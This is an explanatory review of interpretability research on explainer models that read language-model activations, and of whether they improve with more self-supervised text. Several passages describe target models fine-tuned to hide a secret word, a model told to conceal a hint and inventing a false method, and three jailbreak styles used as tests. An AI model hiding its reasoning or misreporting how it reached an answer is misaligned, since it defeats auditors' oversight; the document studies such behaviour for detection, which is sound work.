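# Do models that explain activations improve with more self-supervised data, and how is their generalisation tested?

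## What is an explainer model, and what would it mean for it to scale and generalise?

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and works on those numbers, layer by layer, before it produces a word. An explainer model is a second language model, trained to take these numbers from the first, called the target model, and describe in words what they contain. Someone auditing a chatbot might want to know what it has inferred about its user, or whether its developer trained it to keep a secret, and the chatbot's own replies may reveal neither. Work on explainers is part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. Nearly all work on explainers dates from 2024 or later.

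Much of the interest in explainers comes from the hope that they will improve with more unannotated data, as language models did. Progress in reading models would then depend largely on computing power. Otherwise, each new ability will need its own examples with answers that someone has written. Generalisation matters as much, because auditors want to use explainers on models and behaviours that nobody has catalogued yet. An explainer that works only on material like its training data would be of little use to them.

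### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector of d numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, d is 4,096. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which carries information from one token to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set this out in equations that come, leaving normalisation aside, to

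h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is a token's vector after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) and m(ℓ) are the updates from attention and the MLP. The running vector h is the residual stream, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it. An activation, in the sense that matters here, is the value of the residual stream at one layer for one token. A sentence of 20 tokens in a model with 32 layers yields 640 activations, or about 2.6 million numbers if d is 4,096.

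Looking at those numbers one by one does not help much. As Barez and colleagues explain, no operation in the model singles out the individual coordinates of the residual stream, so a concept may lie along any direction in the space. Two older tools make use of this. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict one property chosen in advance, such as whether a film review is positive. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An explainer returns sentences, whereas a probe returns a score for its chosen property and an SAE returns a list of directions that somebody must still interpret.

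### From a target prompt to an answer

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the procedure with a model that has been fine-tuned (trained further on narrow data) to play the word game Taboo. The model gives hints about a secret word, in this case "tree", without ever writing it.

The investigator runs the target model on a prompt that does not contain "tree" and copies the activation at the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply. She then writes a prompt for the explainer that contains, in order, the number of the layer the activation came from, a placeholder token (a question mark) for each copied vector, and a question in ordinary English, such as what the secret word is. While the explainer processes this prompt, the software adds the copied activation to the explainer's residual stream at the placeholder, just after the second layer. The remaining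 layers process the result, and the explainer generates "tree".

The adding step follows a short formula. Let h be the explainer's own activation at the placeholder and v the vector copied from the target model. The software replaces h with

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where the double bars denote the length of a vector. Take two dimensions instead of thousands, with h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 2). The length of h is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the length of v is 2. Dividing v by its length gives (0, 1), a vector of length one in the same direction. Multiplying by 5 gives (0, 5), and adding that to h gives h′ = (3, 9).

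If v were (0, 200), the result would still be (3, 9). The formula keeps the copied vector's direction but discards its length, so the explainer loses any information the target model encodes in the length. This lets one explainer take vectors of very different lengths, from early and late layers or from an SAE dictionary, without recalibration. Karvonen and colleagues add the vector to the existing activation because replacing the activation, as earlier work did, made activations grow excessively during training. Later projects have mostly kept this method, though *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports a small change to the formula among its improvements.

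The explainer in this example starts as a copy of the target model from before the Taboo fine-tuning. Training changes only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the original ones. The Taboo example is a success chosen for a diagram. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their explainers often guess wrong, and that they usually answer anyway because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

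### From untrained readers to trained explainers

The first versions of this idea involved no training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) took an activation from one prompt and substituted it for a token's activation in a second prompt designed to draw out its content, such as "Tell me facts about X". When the method was applied at successive layers to the last token of "Alexander the Great", it described first Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only later Alexander. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) did much the same with a prompt asking the model to summarise or repeat the message at the placeholder. On a text-game dataset, it recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the information about objects' states, roughly matching a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

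Both groups recognised that the model reading the activation also has knowledge of its own, which remains a problem for the field. Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that the layers after the patch can add information, so a correct reading shows that the later computation can extract a fact from the activation, but not that the activation alone stored it. Chen and colleagues give the example of an activation that yields "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation may have held the whole thought, or only "Mount Everest", with the model completing the sentence from its own knowledge. They scored each word by how much its probability falls when the activation is removed. This helps, but the probability can also fall for a word that the model inferred from "Mount Everest".

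Untrained readers are also fragile, because ordinary training doesn't prepare a model to receive a vector from another layer in the middle of a prompt. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) therefore trained the reader to answer open-ended questions about activations, a task they also called LatentQA. They fine-tuned a model on activations paired with questions and answers, the way developers train image models with questions about pictures.

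The explainers of 2025 and 2026 build on that step. Activation oracles, the explainers in the Taboo example, learn from a mixture of question answering, classification and predicting surrounding text. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) introduced the predictive concept decoder in a paper of that name. In this design, an encoder passes only a few active concepts from the activation to the answering model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a pair of models, one that puts an activation into words and one that rebuilds the activation from those words. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent family. Given a direction, its model produces a sample of text that drives the target model's activations that way, rather than a description.

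### Where the answers come from

Training an explainer on questions about activations requires answers, but nobody knows the correct ones. Pan and colleagues had OpenAI's o1-preview model write their dataset of 16,732 question-answer points. The target model receives a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the questions ask about the assistant's tone or persona. o1-preview can answer because it is given the instruction, but its answers describe that instruction, and it is an assumption that a particular activation from the conversation also holds the same information. The abstract of *LatentQA* accordingly calls the dataset "pseudo-labeled". De Schamphelaere and colleagues argue that labels from humans or language models amount to a guess about what activations contain.

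A wrong guess does more harm than adding noise. If the activation comes from the user's message and contains nothing about pirates, training still rewards the explainer for producing the label. The explainer then learns to give the most common answer to that sort of question, even when the activation doesn't support it.

Checking labels against the target model's answers can improve them. Huang and colleagues trained partly on a set of dialogues about user attributes such as marital status. The dataset's makers had asked the target model several questions and kept only the dialogues where its answers fitted the attribute. This ties the label to how the target behaves, but it requires extra runs of the target model and discards some dialogues, and the paper still describes the labels as noisy.

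Self-supervised data requires no guesswork about the correct answer, because the answer comes from the text or from the activations themselves. The main example is context prediction. Karvonen and colleagues take the activations of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens from ordinary text and train the explainer to produce the 1 to 20 tokens immediately before or after them. The two stretches never overlap, so the explainer cannot succeed by naming the tokens whose activations it received. Any corpus supplies a practically unlimited number of these examples. Anthropic compares the task's role to that of pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a language model learns from raw text.

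Explanations can also be checked against the activations themselves, as in the natural language autoencoder. De Schamphelaere and colleagues run the explainer's text through the target model and reward the explainer according to the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) between the resulting activations and the original direction. Anyone with the target model can repeat this check.

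The answers in self-supervised data are certain, but the questions are rarely ones people need answered. An auditor doesn't need to be told the previous eleven tokens of a document she already has. The hope is that practice on such questions builds a general ability to get information out of activations, which a smaller labelled set can then direct towards questions people care about. Huang and colleagues follow that order, training first on web text and then on questions about users.

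### The argument for end-to-end training

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of both the LatentQA and the predictive concept decoder papers, has given the most explicit argument for expecting explainer models to improve with more training data. He starts with the limits of manual work. Researchers have built agents that propose and test hypotheses about what activations do, but these agents use off-the-shelf models that weren't trained for the task, and Huang and colleagues describe those models' capabilities as the bottleneck. A developer can instead train an assistant end to end to predict a target model's behaviour from its activations, using as many examples as the budget allows, because running the target provides the correct answers. Steinhardt argues that an assistant that predicts well over enough varied cases must have learnt something about the target's internal structure.

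That knowledge would be useless if people could not extract it from the assistant's weights. The second half of the proposal is therefore to build the assistant so that they can, for instance by forcing everything through a narrow channel that a person can inspect. This gives researchers an obvious way to use more compute and data, which they lack when they study a network component by component.

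A sceptic might reply that an explainer can predict well without explaining well. Anthropic gives the case of a target model that has registered several facts about a user without combining them. An explainer trained to report nationality might combine those facts itself and answer that the user is Irish. The prediction would be right, but it would be a false account of what the target model had worked out. There is some evidence that this problem can get worse with training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reran the natural language autoencoder recipe on three open models and found that confabulation (asserting things the context does not support) rose as the rebuilt activations became more accurate.

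So the part of Steinhardt's argument about training looks solid to the extent that performance on the objective improves with data. Whether better performance also means better explanations is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what one measures.

### Loss, held-out score and out-of-distribution score

Training loss is the quantity that training reduces. For context prediction, it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the explainer gives to each correct token. The loss is 1.39 if the explainer gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, and 0.69 if it gives each a probability of one half. For an autoencoder, the loss is a distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one.

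A model's loss can fall without its explanations improving. In the pretraining task of Huang and colleagues, the decoder predicts each token from both the encoded activations and the earlier tokens of the continuation. Some of the drop in loss could therefore come from the decoder adapting to the style of web text, which it can do without using the activations. Measuring the loss on new text rules out memorisation but not this adaptation. In the same paper, the loss kept falling while measures of concept interpretability levelled off.

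The held-out score is the share of correct answers on new examples of the tasks used in training, such as sentiment questions about new film reviews. The out-of-distribution score is the share of correct answers on tasks unlike those in training. *Reading Between the Layers*, a follow-up to the activation oracle work, measures both separately. It evaluates explainers on seven classification tasks that were included in training, such as sentiment and verb tense, and seven that were not, such as identifying the language of a text, with 750 evaluation points for each task.

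Only these two scores measure explanation, and the held-out score measures it only for the kinds of question used in training. An explainer that scores well on those questions can still do badly on others. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* finds signal on tasks close to training, including the prediction of neighbouring tokens. But when a target model changed its answer to suit the user and then reasoned towards that answer without mentioning the user, the oracle could not reliably distinguish this reasoning from ordinary reasoning.

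A claim that explainers "scale" is therefore clear only if it specifies which measure improves. Published claims differ on this more than their wording suggests. Pan and colleagues show that more data lowers the loss on evaluation questions, but they report task accuracy only when they vary the size of the model. The abstract of the predictive concept decoder paper refers to the interpretability of the encoder's concepts and to performance on applications. Anthropic's claim for activation oracles concerns tasks far from training, which is the most demanding standard of the three. The kind of data added also matters. "More data" can mean more web text, more question-answer pairs or new kinds of task, and only adding web text bears directly on whether self-supervision is enough.

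### Four respects in which a test can be unfamiliar

"Out of distribution" means little until one says in what respect. For explainers there are four that matter, and a test can combine them.

The target model may be new, either a fine-tuned version of the model that supplied the training activations, as in the Taboo example, or a different model. A different model's vectors may not have the same number of entries, so something has to translate them. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) does this with adapters, small trained modules that convert each model's activations into inputs for a single shared explainer. An adapter must be trained on data from the new model, so that model is no longer entirely new.

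The test text may differ from the training text in language, subject or format. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained their explainer on English web text and tested it on nine other languages, eight programming languages and four sources of mathematics.

A third possibility is a new concept or question, which can be more or less different from those in training. Huang and colleagues trained on 78 user attributes and tested on two others, gender and age, so the concept changed but the form of the question stayed the same. Asking about a secret word is a much bigger step for an explainer that learnt from questions about tone and sentiment.

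Finally, the test vectors may differ in kind from those used in training. Karvonen and colleagues drew their training activations from layers at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the target model's depth, so a vector from another depth would be new to their explainers, as would one from a token position that training never sampled. Some test vectors are not strictly activations. A difference vector is the activation of a fine-tuned model minus that of the original model on the same prompt, and it isolates what fine-tuning changed. A dictionary direction comes from an SAE and need not match the activation of any text. The injection formula gives all of these vectors the same length, but their directions may still differ from those in training. Whether a kind of vector is new depends on how the explainer was trained. Dictionary directions made up half of the examples in the reinforcement-learning phase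 of De Schamphelaere and colleagues, but the main training mixture for activation oracles contained none.

Realistic audits tend to differ from training in several of these respects at once. In one test by Karvonen and colleagues, the explainer receives difference vectors from a model fine-tuned on, for example, risky financial advice. Both the target model and the kind of vector are new to the explainer, which makes a good result impressive. If the result were poor, however, the experimenters would need further tests that change one respect at a time to find out which change had caused it.

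## Do predictive concept decoders improve with more web text?

Predictive concept decoders (PCDs) offer a fairly clean test of whether more unlabelled text makes explainers better. The first phase of their training uses only web text, and Huang and colleagues tried budgets from 9 million to 144 million tokens. The later question-answering data was the same for every budget, so differences between the resulting explainers should come from the first phase. The results suggest that more text helps up to 72 million tokens. Beyond that, some measures level off and the others have no reported results.

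### Training on 48 tokens at a time

Each training example is a 48-token passage from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, split into a prefix, a middle and a suffix of 16 tokens each. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the chat version of Meta's 8B model), processes the prefix and the middle. The explainer receives the target model's layer-15 activations for the middle tokens and must predict the suffix from them.

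The explainer never receives the prefix, but the prefix affects the activations it receives. Suppose a recipe names its dish in the prefix and lists ingredients in the middle. Attention may have carried the dish's name into the activations of the ingredients, and an explainer that can find the name there will predict the suffix better. Working out the middle tokens would also help it predict the suffix.

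The explainer has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder holds a dictionary of 32,768 directions, called concepts, or eight times as many as an activation has coordinates. It turns an activation a into

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

Each row of the matrix W_enc is one concept's direction, so W_enc · a scores each concept by how far the activation a points in that direction. The bias b shifts the scores. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W_emb converts the result back into a vector of 4,096 numbers. Training adjusts W_enc, b and W_emb.

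In a two-dimensional example, the activation is (3, 1) and four concepts have directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). If b is zero, the scores are 3, 1, 2.6 and −3. An encoder that keeps two concepts passes on the two highest scores, 3 and 2.6. If W_emb uses the same directions as W_enc, as it does at the start of training, the output is 3 × (1, 0) + 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.56, 2.08). Training would penalise an SAE for the difference between this output and (3, 1), but the PCD's encoder only has to send something the decoder can use.

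The decoder is a copy of the target model with a LoRA adapter. It receives the 16 encoded vectors at its bottom layer, followed by the suffix, and the loss is

L = −Σ log p(s_t | s_1, …, s_(t−1), a′_1, …, a′_16)

where s_t is the t-th suffix token and the sum runs from t = 1 to 16. Huang and colleagues treat the suffix so far as a kind of question and the next token as its answer. The encoder has access to neither, so it cannot tailor its 16 concepts to one question and has to pick concepts that will be useful for whatever comes next. A person can then read the list of active concepts and see what the decoder had to go on.

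One practical problem needed fixing. In a run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped ranking among the top 16 for any token. Such a concept contributes nothing to the prediction, so the main loss has no way of improving it. Huang and colleagues therefore added an auxiliary loss:

L_aux = −(ε / 500) · Σ w_i · a

Among concepts that have been inactive for the last million tokens, the sum includes the 500 whose directions w_i have the largest dot products with the current activation a. Lowering this loss raises those dot products, which turns the unused directions towards an activation that actually occurs. The constant ε is 0.0001, which keeps the change small. With this loss added, over 90 per cent of concepts stayed active at 72 million tokens. Two simpler remedies failed: giving all directions the same length, and starting with many active concepts before gradually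 reducing the number.

### Clearer concepts, up to a point

The decoder's loss falls steadily throughout training. Huang and colleagues measured in two ways whether the concepts also become clearer to a person.

The auto-interpretability score measures how well a description of a concept predicts when the concept is active. An automated pipeline collects the passages of new web text that activate the concept most strongly and writes a description, such as "mentions of jeans or denim". Another model, fine-tuned for this task, uses only the description to guess how strongly the concept activates on each token of other passages. The score is the correlation between these guesses and the real activations, so a perfect description would score 1 and a useless one about 0. The reported score is an average over 400 randomly chosen concepts.

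Concept coverage measures whether the dictionary contains concepts for things one would want to know, in this case user attributes such as marital status. For each attribute, the researchers set up a balanced two-way classification task and tried to solve it with a threshold on a single concept's activation. They report the held-out accuracy of the best concept. An attribute spread over several concepts would score poorly on this measure, even though a decoder could combine them.

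The researchers trained decoders on 18, 36, 72 and 144 million tokens. These totals count only tokens that pass through the encoder, so 72 million tokens correspond to 4.5 million passages. Without the auxiliary loss, the auto-interpretability score was already flat between 36 and 72 million tokens, and coverage fell. With the loss, both measures rose with more text and began to flatten somewhere past 100 million tokens.

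Huang and colleagues trained several SAEs, which also learn a dictionary of directions, on the same text as the PCD. Below 36 million tokens, the PCD's concepts scored better than those of SAEs with either 16 or 50 active concepts. With more text, the SAEs with 50 active concepts overtook the PCD, largely because its scores had levelled off while theirs kept rising. In preliminary experiments, allowing the PCD more active concepts did not produce a similar gain. This is a reason to choose an SAE when there is plenty of text and the only goal is a readable dictionary.

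### Why the concepts stop improving

Unlike a PCD, an SAE has no trained decoder, reconstructs activations instead of predicting text, and works on the current token instead of future ones. To find out which of these differences mattered, Huang and colleagues built SAEs that lie between the two designs. These rebuild the activation like an ordinary SAE, but the rebuilt activation then replaces the original in the target model, and the loss uses KL divergence to measure how much the model's output probabilities change. One version compared the probabilities at the middle tokens and the other at the suffix tokens.

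Both versions levelled off as the PCD had, and their coverage declined with more data. Neither has a trained decoder, so the decoder can't be the whole explanation. The version that looked only at the current tokens also levelled off, so the focus on future text is unlikely to be the cause. The remaining explanation is the training objective, since the methods trained on the model's outputs levelled off early while the method trained to reconstruct the activation did not.

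The authors suggest that predicting outputs may be too "easy" compared with reconstruction and so give a sparser training signal. This is plausible because an SAE has to approximately reconstruct all 4,096 numbers in an activation, including many that make no difference to the next few words. An explainer that predicts 16 tokens of web text can ignore those, and once it has captured what matters for the 16 tokens, it has little to learn from further passages. *Building Better Activation Oracles* makes a related complaint that predicting web text mainly requires knowing the preceding text, not what the model is thinking.

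But one result fits the explanation less well. Huang and colleagues also tried training the PCD to match the target model's full probabilities for each suffix token, whereas the standard loss rewards only the token that came next. They expected an improvement because a distribution carries more information than a single token. Instead, the concepts seemed to stop improving sooner, so a richer signal of the same kind was evidently not enough. They leave the problem to future work.

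The other design comparisons provide little evidence about the plateau because they used 18 million tokens, well before the curve flattens. Changing the size of the LoRA adapter had no clear effect on the concepts, and increasing the number of active concepts brought at most small gains. A change that made no difference at that scale might still matter at 144 million tokens.

### From web text to questions about users

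In the second phase of training, Huang and colleagues freeze the encoder and fine-tune the decoder on questions about what the target model assumes about its user. Half of the training examples are still web text, to limit forgetting.

The questions come from SynthSys, a dataset that Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) built for this purpose in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*. It covers 80 attributes, each with 3 to 20 possible values. In one example, a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) mentions that the user exercises a few times each month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat per day. The attribute is exercise frequency and the value is monthly. The explainer receives activations from the user's message only, so it can't read the system prompt directly and has to rely on traces of the prompt, or of what the model inferred from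 it, in those activations.

To check the labels against the target model's behaviour, Choi and colleagues sampled two replies to each dialogue and had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge which value each reply assumed. They kept a dialogue only if the intended value was the most probable, and more probable than when they removed the system prompt. The second condition is needed because models have default assumptions, such as the target's tendency to assume the United States when asked about a user's country. For the 8B model, they kept 78,964 of 399,232 dialogues, about one in five.

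This filter also makes the test easier, because it discards dialogues in which the model's assumption was weak or inconsistent. The system prompts are also rather blunt, and somewhat unrealistic, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. Choi and colleagues held out six attributes and also tested their own decoders, which have no bottleneck, on real conversations. In those conversations, the 8B decoder's answers matched the target model's apparent belief about the user's gender 73 per cent of the time and the user's actual gender 61 per cent of the time. The PCD test is narrower, as it uses SynthSys's own format and holds out only gender and age.

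More web text clearly helps on those two attributes. PCDs with little pretraining did much worse than a LatentQA decoder, which has the same design without the encoder and so receives the complete activations. From 36 million tokens, PCDs were about level with this baseline, despite receiving only 16 concepts per token. They performed poorly when the researchers replaced the trained encoder with their best SAE and kept it frozen throughout. The SAE's concepts were less useful to this decoder than those from an encoder trained alongside it, though the SAE's may be easier for people to read.

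The decoder sometimes receives concepts that a person would not look for. In one example, a user asks about hormonal imbalances after a system prompt has mentioned male-pattern genetics, and the descriptions of the relevant active concepts refer to the names Jeff and Luis. The decoder can learn that these concepts are associated with male users, whereas a human auditor would have to guess.

Huang and colleagues then removed the bottleneck at test time and gave the same decoders the complete activations. This raised accuracy at 18 million tokens but lowered it at 36 and 72 million. Without the bottleneck, accuracy stopped improving after 18 million tokens. They conclude that extra text teaches the encoder to pass more of the relevant information through the bottleneck. If so, much of the improvement on this test comes from reducing a limitation of the PCD's own design, and an explainer without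 a bottleneck would have gained less from the extra text.

Another possible reading is that the decoders became more specialised to compressed inputs the longer they trained, since they never received complete activations in training. Removing the bottleneck would then hurt the later versions for reasons unrelated to how much they can extract. A clean test would be to train a series of decoders without the bottleneck, one at each budget, and see where their accuracy levels off.

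### Jailbreaks, hints and injected concepts

The remaining tests are further from the training data. Their questions are about what the target model is thinking about or how it got an answer, whereas the fine-tuning questions are about users. Most of the results come from the PCD trained on 72 million tokens, with versions at 9, 18 and 36 million for comparison. Huang and colleagues also tried allowing 32, 64 or unlimited active concepts at test time, instead of the usual 16.

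A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into producing something it would normally refuse. The researchers applied three known kinds to 50 harmful actions. One spreads the words of the request across a storytelling game, another hides the request among harmless ones, and the third sets it inside a character's dream. They gave the explainers activations from the prompt, without the reply, and asked what the assistant was thinking about. They tried three wordings of this question and kept the best one for each method and jailbreak. An explainer's answer counted as awareness if it explicitly named the harmful action.

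On the dream jailbreak, the PCD named the action in 50 per cent of cases, while every other method, including asking the target model itself, stayed below 30 per cent. On the storytelling game, the most complicated of the three, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the PCD's score. More pretraining consistently increased awareness, but on the storytelling game awareness appeared only at around 72 million tokens, the largest budget tested. Doubling the number of active concepts to 32 improved results, but using 64 could worsen them, presumably because the input then differed too much from anything in training.

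These scores are limited evidence about the target model's awareness. The dream prompt and the prompt with harmless requests both spell out the harmful action, so an explainer that recovered those words from the activations would pass, whether or not the activations also encoded that the model was about to do something harmful. The scores do improve with more text, but this could be because the explainer gets better at recovering prompts.

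The secret-hint test raises the same difficulty. The researchers asked the target model for prime numbers from the 9,950th to the 9,999th, after confirming that it had not memorised them. They then gave it the answer as a secret hint and told it to pretend it had worked the number out. When asked afterwards how it got the answer, the model mostly invented a method. The explainers mentioned the hint far more often than the model did. The PCD without its bottleneck did best, with LatentQA close behind, and some of the PCD's answers repeated the hint almost word for word.

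Here every variant of the PCD improved with more pretraining, including the one without a bottleneck, so better compression cannot explain all of the gain from extra text, regardless of the results for user attributes. With 16 active concepts, however, the PCD again reached a non-trivial score only at 72 million tokens.

The test with injected concepts is the most convincing of the three because recovering the prompt, "Hi.", would not help the explainer. The researchers took 58 concepts from an earlier study of introspection in Anthropic's Claude models. For each concept, they generated two short passages with similar wording, only one of which hinted at the concept. They subtracted one passage's activations from the other's to get a direction for the concept, then shifted the target model's activations for "Hi." along that direction. They then asked the explainer whether the assistant was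 thinking about any specific concepts. After an injection of "Trees", one PCD answer described the structure and function of tree roots.

Neither phase of training had included activations altered in this way, yet PCDs named the right concept much more often than LatentQA or the target model did. With the usual 16 active concepts, the PCDs' performance rose with more pretraining until it matched that of the version with no bottleneck. This supports the view that extra text helps the encoder pass on more of the relevant information, even for unfamiliar kinds of vectors. The readable part of the system did less well. Both the PCD and SAE dictionaries reliably had something related among the entries closest to each injected direction, but the SAE had more directly relevant entries.

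LatentQA did worse than the PCD on jailbreaks and injected concepts, even though it trained on the same 72 million tokens of web text and the same questions about users. With its bottleneck removed, the PCD has the same design as LatentQA, yet it still did substantially better on jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues suggest that training through the bottleneck forces the decoder to attend to more specific concepts. Since the two explainers performed differently after training on the same amount of text, token counts alone will not predict how good an explainer is.

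### Checking the decoder against its concepts

The bottleneck lowers accuracy on some tasks, but it provides a way to check the decoder's answers. Huang and colleagues tried this on 50 harmful requests that the target model refused, typically citing the user's safety. When asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts included legal or formal contexts.

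This support is weaker than it sounds because the same description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active for reasons unrelated to the law. A comparison with harmless requests would help show whether the concept is related to refusing.

A second example has stronger support. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often wrongly ranks 9.11 above 9.9. When asked which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates in around 30 per cent of cases, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90 per cent. Earlier work had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error, so an experiment on the target model supports the explanation. Both examples used the version trained on 72 million tokens, so they don't show whether this kind of checking becomes more reliable with more text.

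### How far the scaling claim goes

Steinhardt calls the approach "scalable by design" in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), referring to the compute and data that go in rather than to the results. Huang and colleagues write in a summary for Transluce, the research organisation behind the work, that PCDs become more accurate and more interpretable with more training, much as language models improve with scale. Their abstract listed at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, still refers to "favorable scaling properties". They are more cautious in the full paper's discussion, where they acknowledge that some measures plateau between 72 and 144 million tokens and suggest that richer objectives or better architectures may be needed to improve them further.

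The comparison with language models looks premature. Language models improve predictably over many orders of magnitude of data, while the case studies cover a factor of eight, from 9 to 72 million tokens. Two of the most striking gains, on the storytelling jailbreak and on the secret hint with 16 concepts, appear only at 72 million tokens. They could be the start of a steep rise, or partly the result of one good training run. Runs with more text also had more training steps, and the experiments do not separate the two effects. Every run reads one layer of the same 8B target model, so it is unknown whether a larger model would need more text or would change where performance plateaus.

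The main gap in the evidence is at 144 million tokens. Huang and colleagues pretrained a PCD on that much text but used the 72-million-token version for every later test, because its concepts scored best before the plateau. This was a reasonable way to pick a model, but it means the case-study curves end just where the encoder's scores level off. The decoder might have kept improving, because coverage is measured one concept at a time and a decoder that combines concepts could still gain after coverage has flattened. It might equally have levelled off or got worse. Checking would have required only fine-tuning and testing the 144-million-token version.

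## How much does self-supervised text add to activation oracles?

Predictive concept decoders train on web text in a separate first phase, so the amount of text is easy to vary. Activation oracles learn from unlabelled text and labelled questions at the same time, so measuring the text's contribution requires changing the mixture and training again. Researchers have done this only a few times, on a small scale. The results support including unlabelled text in the mixture, but they are a poor basis for predicting the effect of using ten times as much.

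### A million training examples

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about one million examples. Of these, 600,000 are context prediction examples, half from FineWeb and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no classification questions, 48,000 from each of seven existing datasets on subjects such as sentiment, verb tense and whether a statement is true. The last 64,000, or 6.4 per cent of the total, are questions about system prompts from the dataset by Pan and colleagues, and they are the only examples that resemble the open-ended questions an auditor would ask.

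The paper is inconsistent about the length of the context-prediction examples. In the main text, Karvonen and colleagues give a range of 1 to 20 tokens, both for the activations supplied and for the text to predict. In the appendix, they give 1 to 50 for both and add that half of the examples supply just one activation. The appendix is probably correct, because it is more detailed and gives the same limit of 50 for the longer classification inputs. If so, the model has to predict an average of 25.5 tokens per example instead of 10.5, often from a single activation.

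Training on all this takes little compute. The million examples come to about 65 million tokens, and a run on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, took 10 hours on one H100 GPU. At that rate, ten times as much data would take about 100 GPU-hours. Karvonen and colleagues do not report a run of that size.

### Adding one dataset at a time

Their main comparison covers four stages of training: the untrained model, an oracle trained only on system-prompt questions, one trained on those plus classification, and one trained on the full mixture, which adds context prediction. The tests included secret-keeping models, facts fine-tuned into the target model and held-out classification tasks. There were 12 combinations of test and target model, across four target models. The oracle trained on the full mixture scored highest in ten and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

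Each stage adds examples as well as variety. The total rises from 64,000 to 400,000 to a million, so an improvement at the last stage could come from longer training on any kind of data. Context prediction is also always added last, so the comparison doesn't test how it would affect an oracle trained only on the system-prompt questions. That case matters to anyone who wants to train an oracle with few labelled datasets.

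The benefit varied a good deal between models. With Qwen3-8B, an oracle trained only on system-prompt questions did poorly at finding secret words and fine-tuned facts. Classification data helped, and context prediction helped more. With Gemma-2-9B, an oracle trained only on system-prompt questions matched or nearly matched the best earlier interpretability methods on secret-keeping tasks, though training on the full mixture gave better results.

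The variation is clearest in the test of fine-tuned facts. The target models had learnt invented details about 100 people, and the oracle had to name, for example, a person's favourite food. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent with no training to about 14 per cent with the full mixture. All three datasets together produced that rise, so unlabelled text accounts for only part of it. For Claude Haiku 3.5, a model from Anthropic, accuracy reached 35 per cent, but all the training mixtures scored within error of one another, so unlabelled text made no measurable difference.

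The Claude result is hard to interpret because the training differed in several ways. Karvonen and colleagues updated all of the Claude oracle's weights instead of using a LoRA adapter, took activations from only one middle layer, and had it predict earlier tokens but not later ones. Claude may also have stored the facts in a more readable form. Any of these could have made the additional text redundant, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

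Not every extra dataset helped. Karvonen and colleagues also produced descriptions for about 45,000 SAE directions and turned them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a direction relates to stadiums. The results were mixed, and they left these questions out of the final mixture. This is slightly at odds with their online summary, where they write that oracles improve "simply by scaling" the quantity and diversity of training data. In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, they make the narrower claim that adding classification and context prediction brings consistent gains.

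### Replacing labelled examples with text

A second experiment, on Qwen3-8B alone, comes closer to isolating the effect of the unlabelled text. Karvonen and colleagues compared three training sets, one of which is a random subset of the full mixture. They report the totals and the 60 per cent share of context prediction. The split of the labelled examples in the middle row is an estimate, based on the assumption that the subset kept the original proportions.

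| Training set | System-prompt questions | Classification | Context prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled only | 64,000 | 336,000 | 0 | 400,000 |
| Mixed, cut to size | about 25,600 | about 134,400 | 240,000 | 400,000 |
| Full mixture | 64,000 | 336,000 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 |

The oracle trained on the smaller mixed set did better on most measures than the one trained on the labelled-only set, even though it had only 160,000 labelled examples rather than 400,000. This is the best evidence that context prediction teaches an activation oracle something useful.

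Karvonen and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity, and they may well be right. The classification data come from seven datasets with around 20 phrasings of each question, so the labelled-only oracle probably learned very little from the last hundred thousand examples. But the mixed oracle may have improved because it received far more feedback, whatever the feedback was about. The two training sets have the same number of examples, but the answer to a classification question is a single yes or no, while a context-prediction example has about 25 tokens to predict, if the appendix is correct. The 240,000 context-prediction examples would then contain roughly 6 million answer tokens, and they replaced labelled examples, 84 per cent of which had one-word answers. The distinction hardly matters for choosing training data, since plentiful feedback is one of the attractions of unlabelled text,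 but it does matter for predicting what happens when there is already a lot of unlabelled text.

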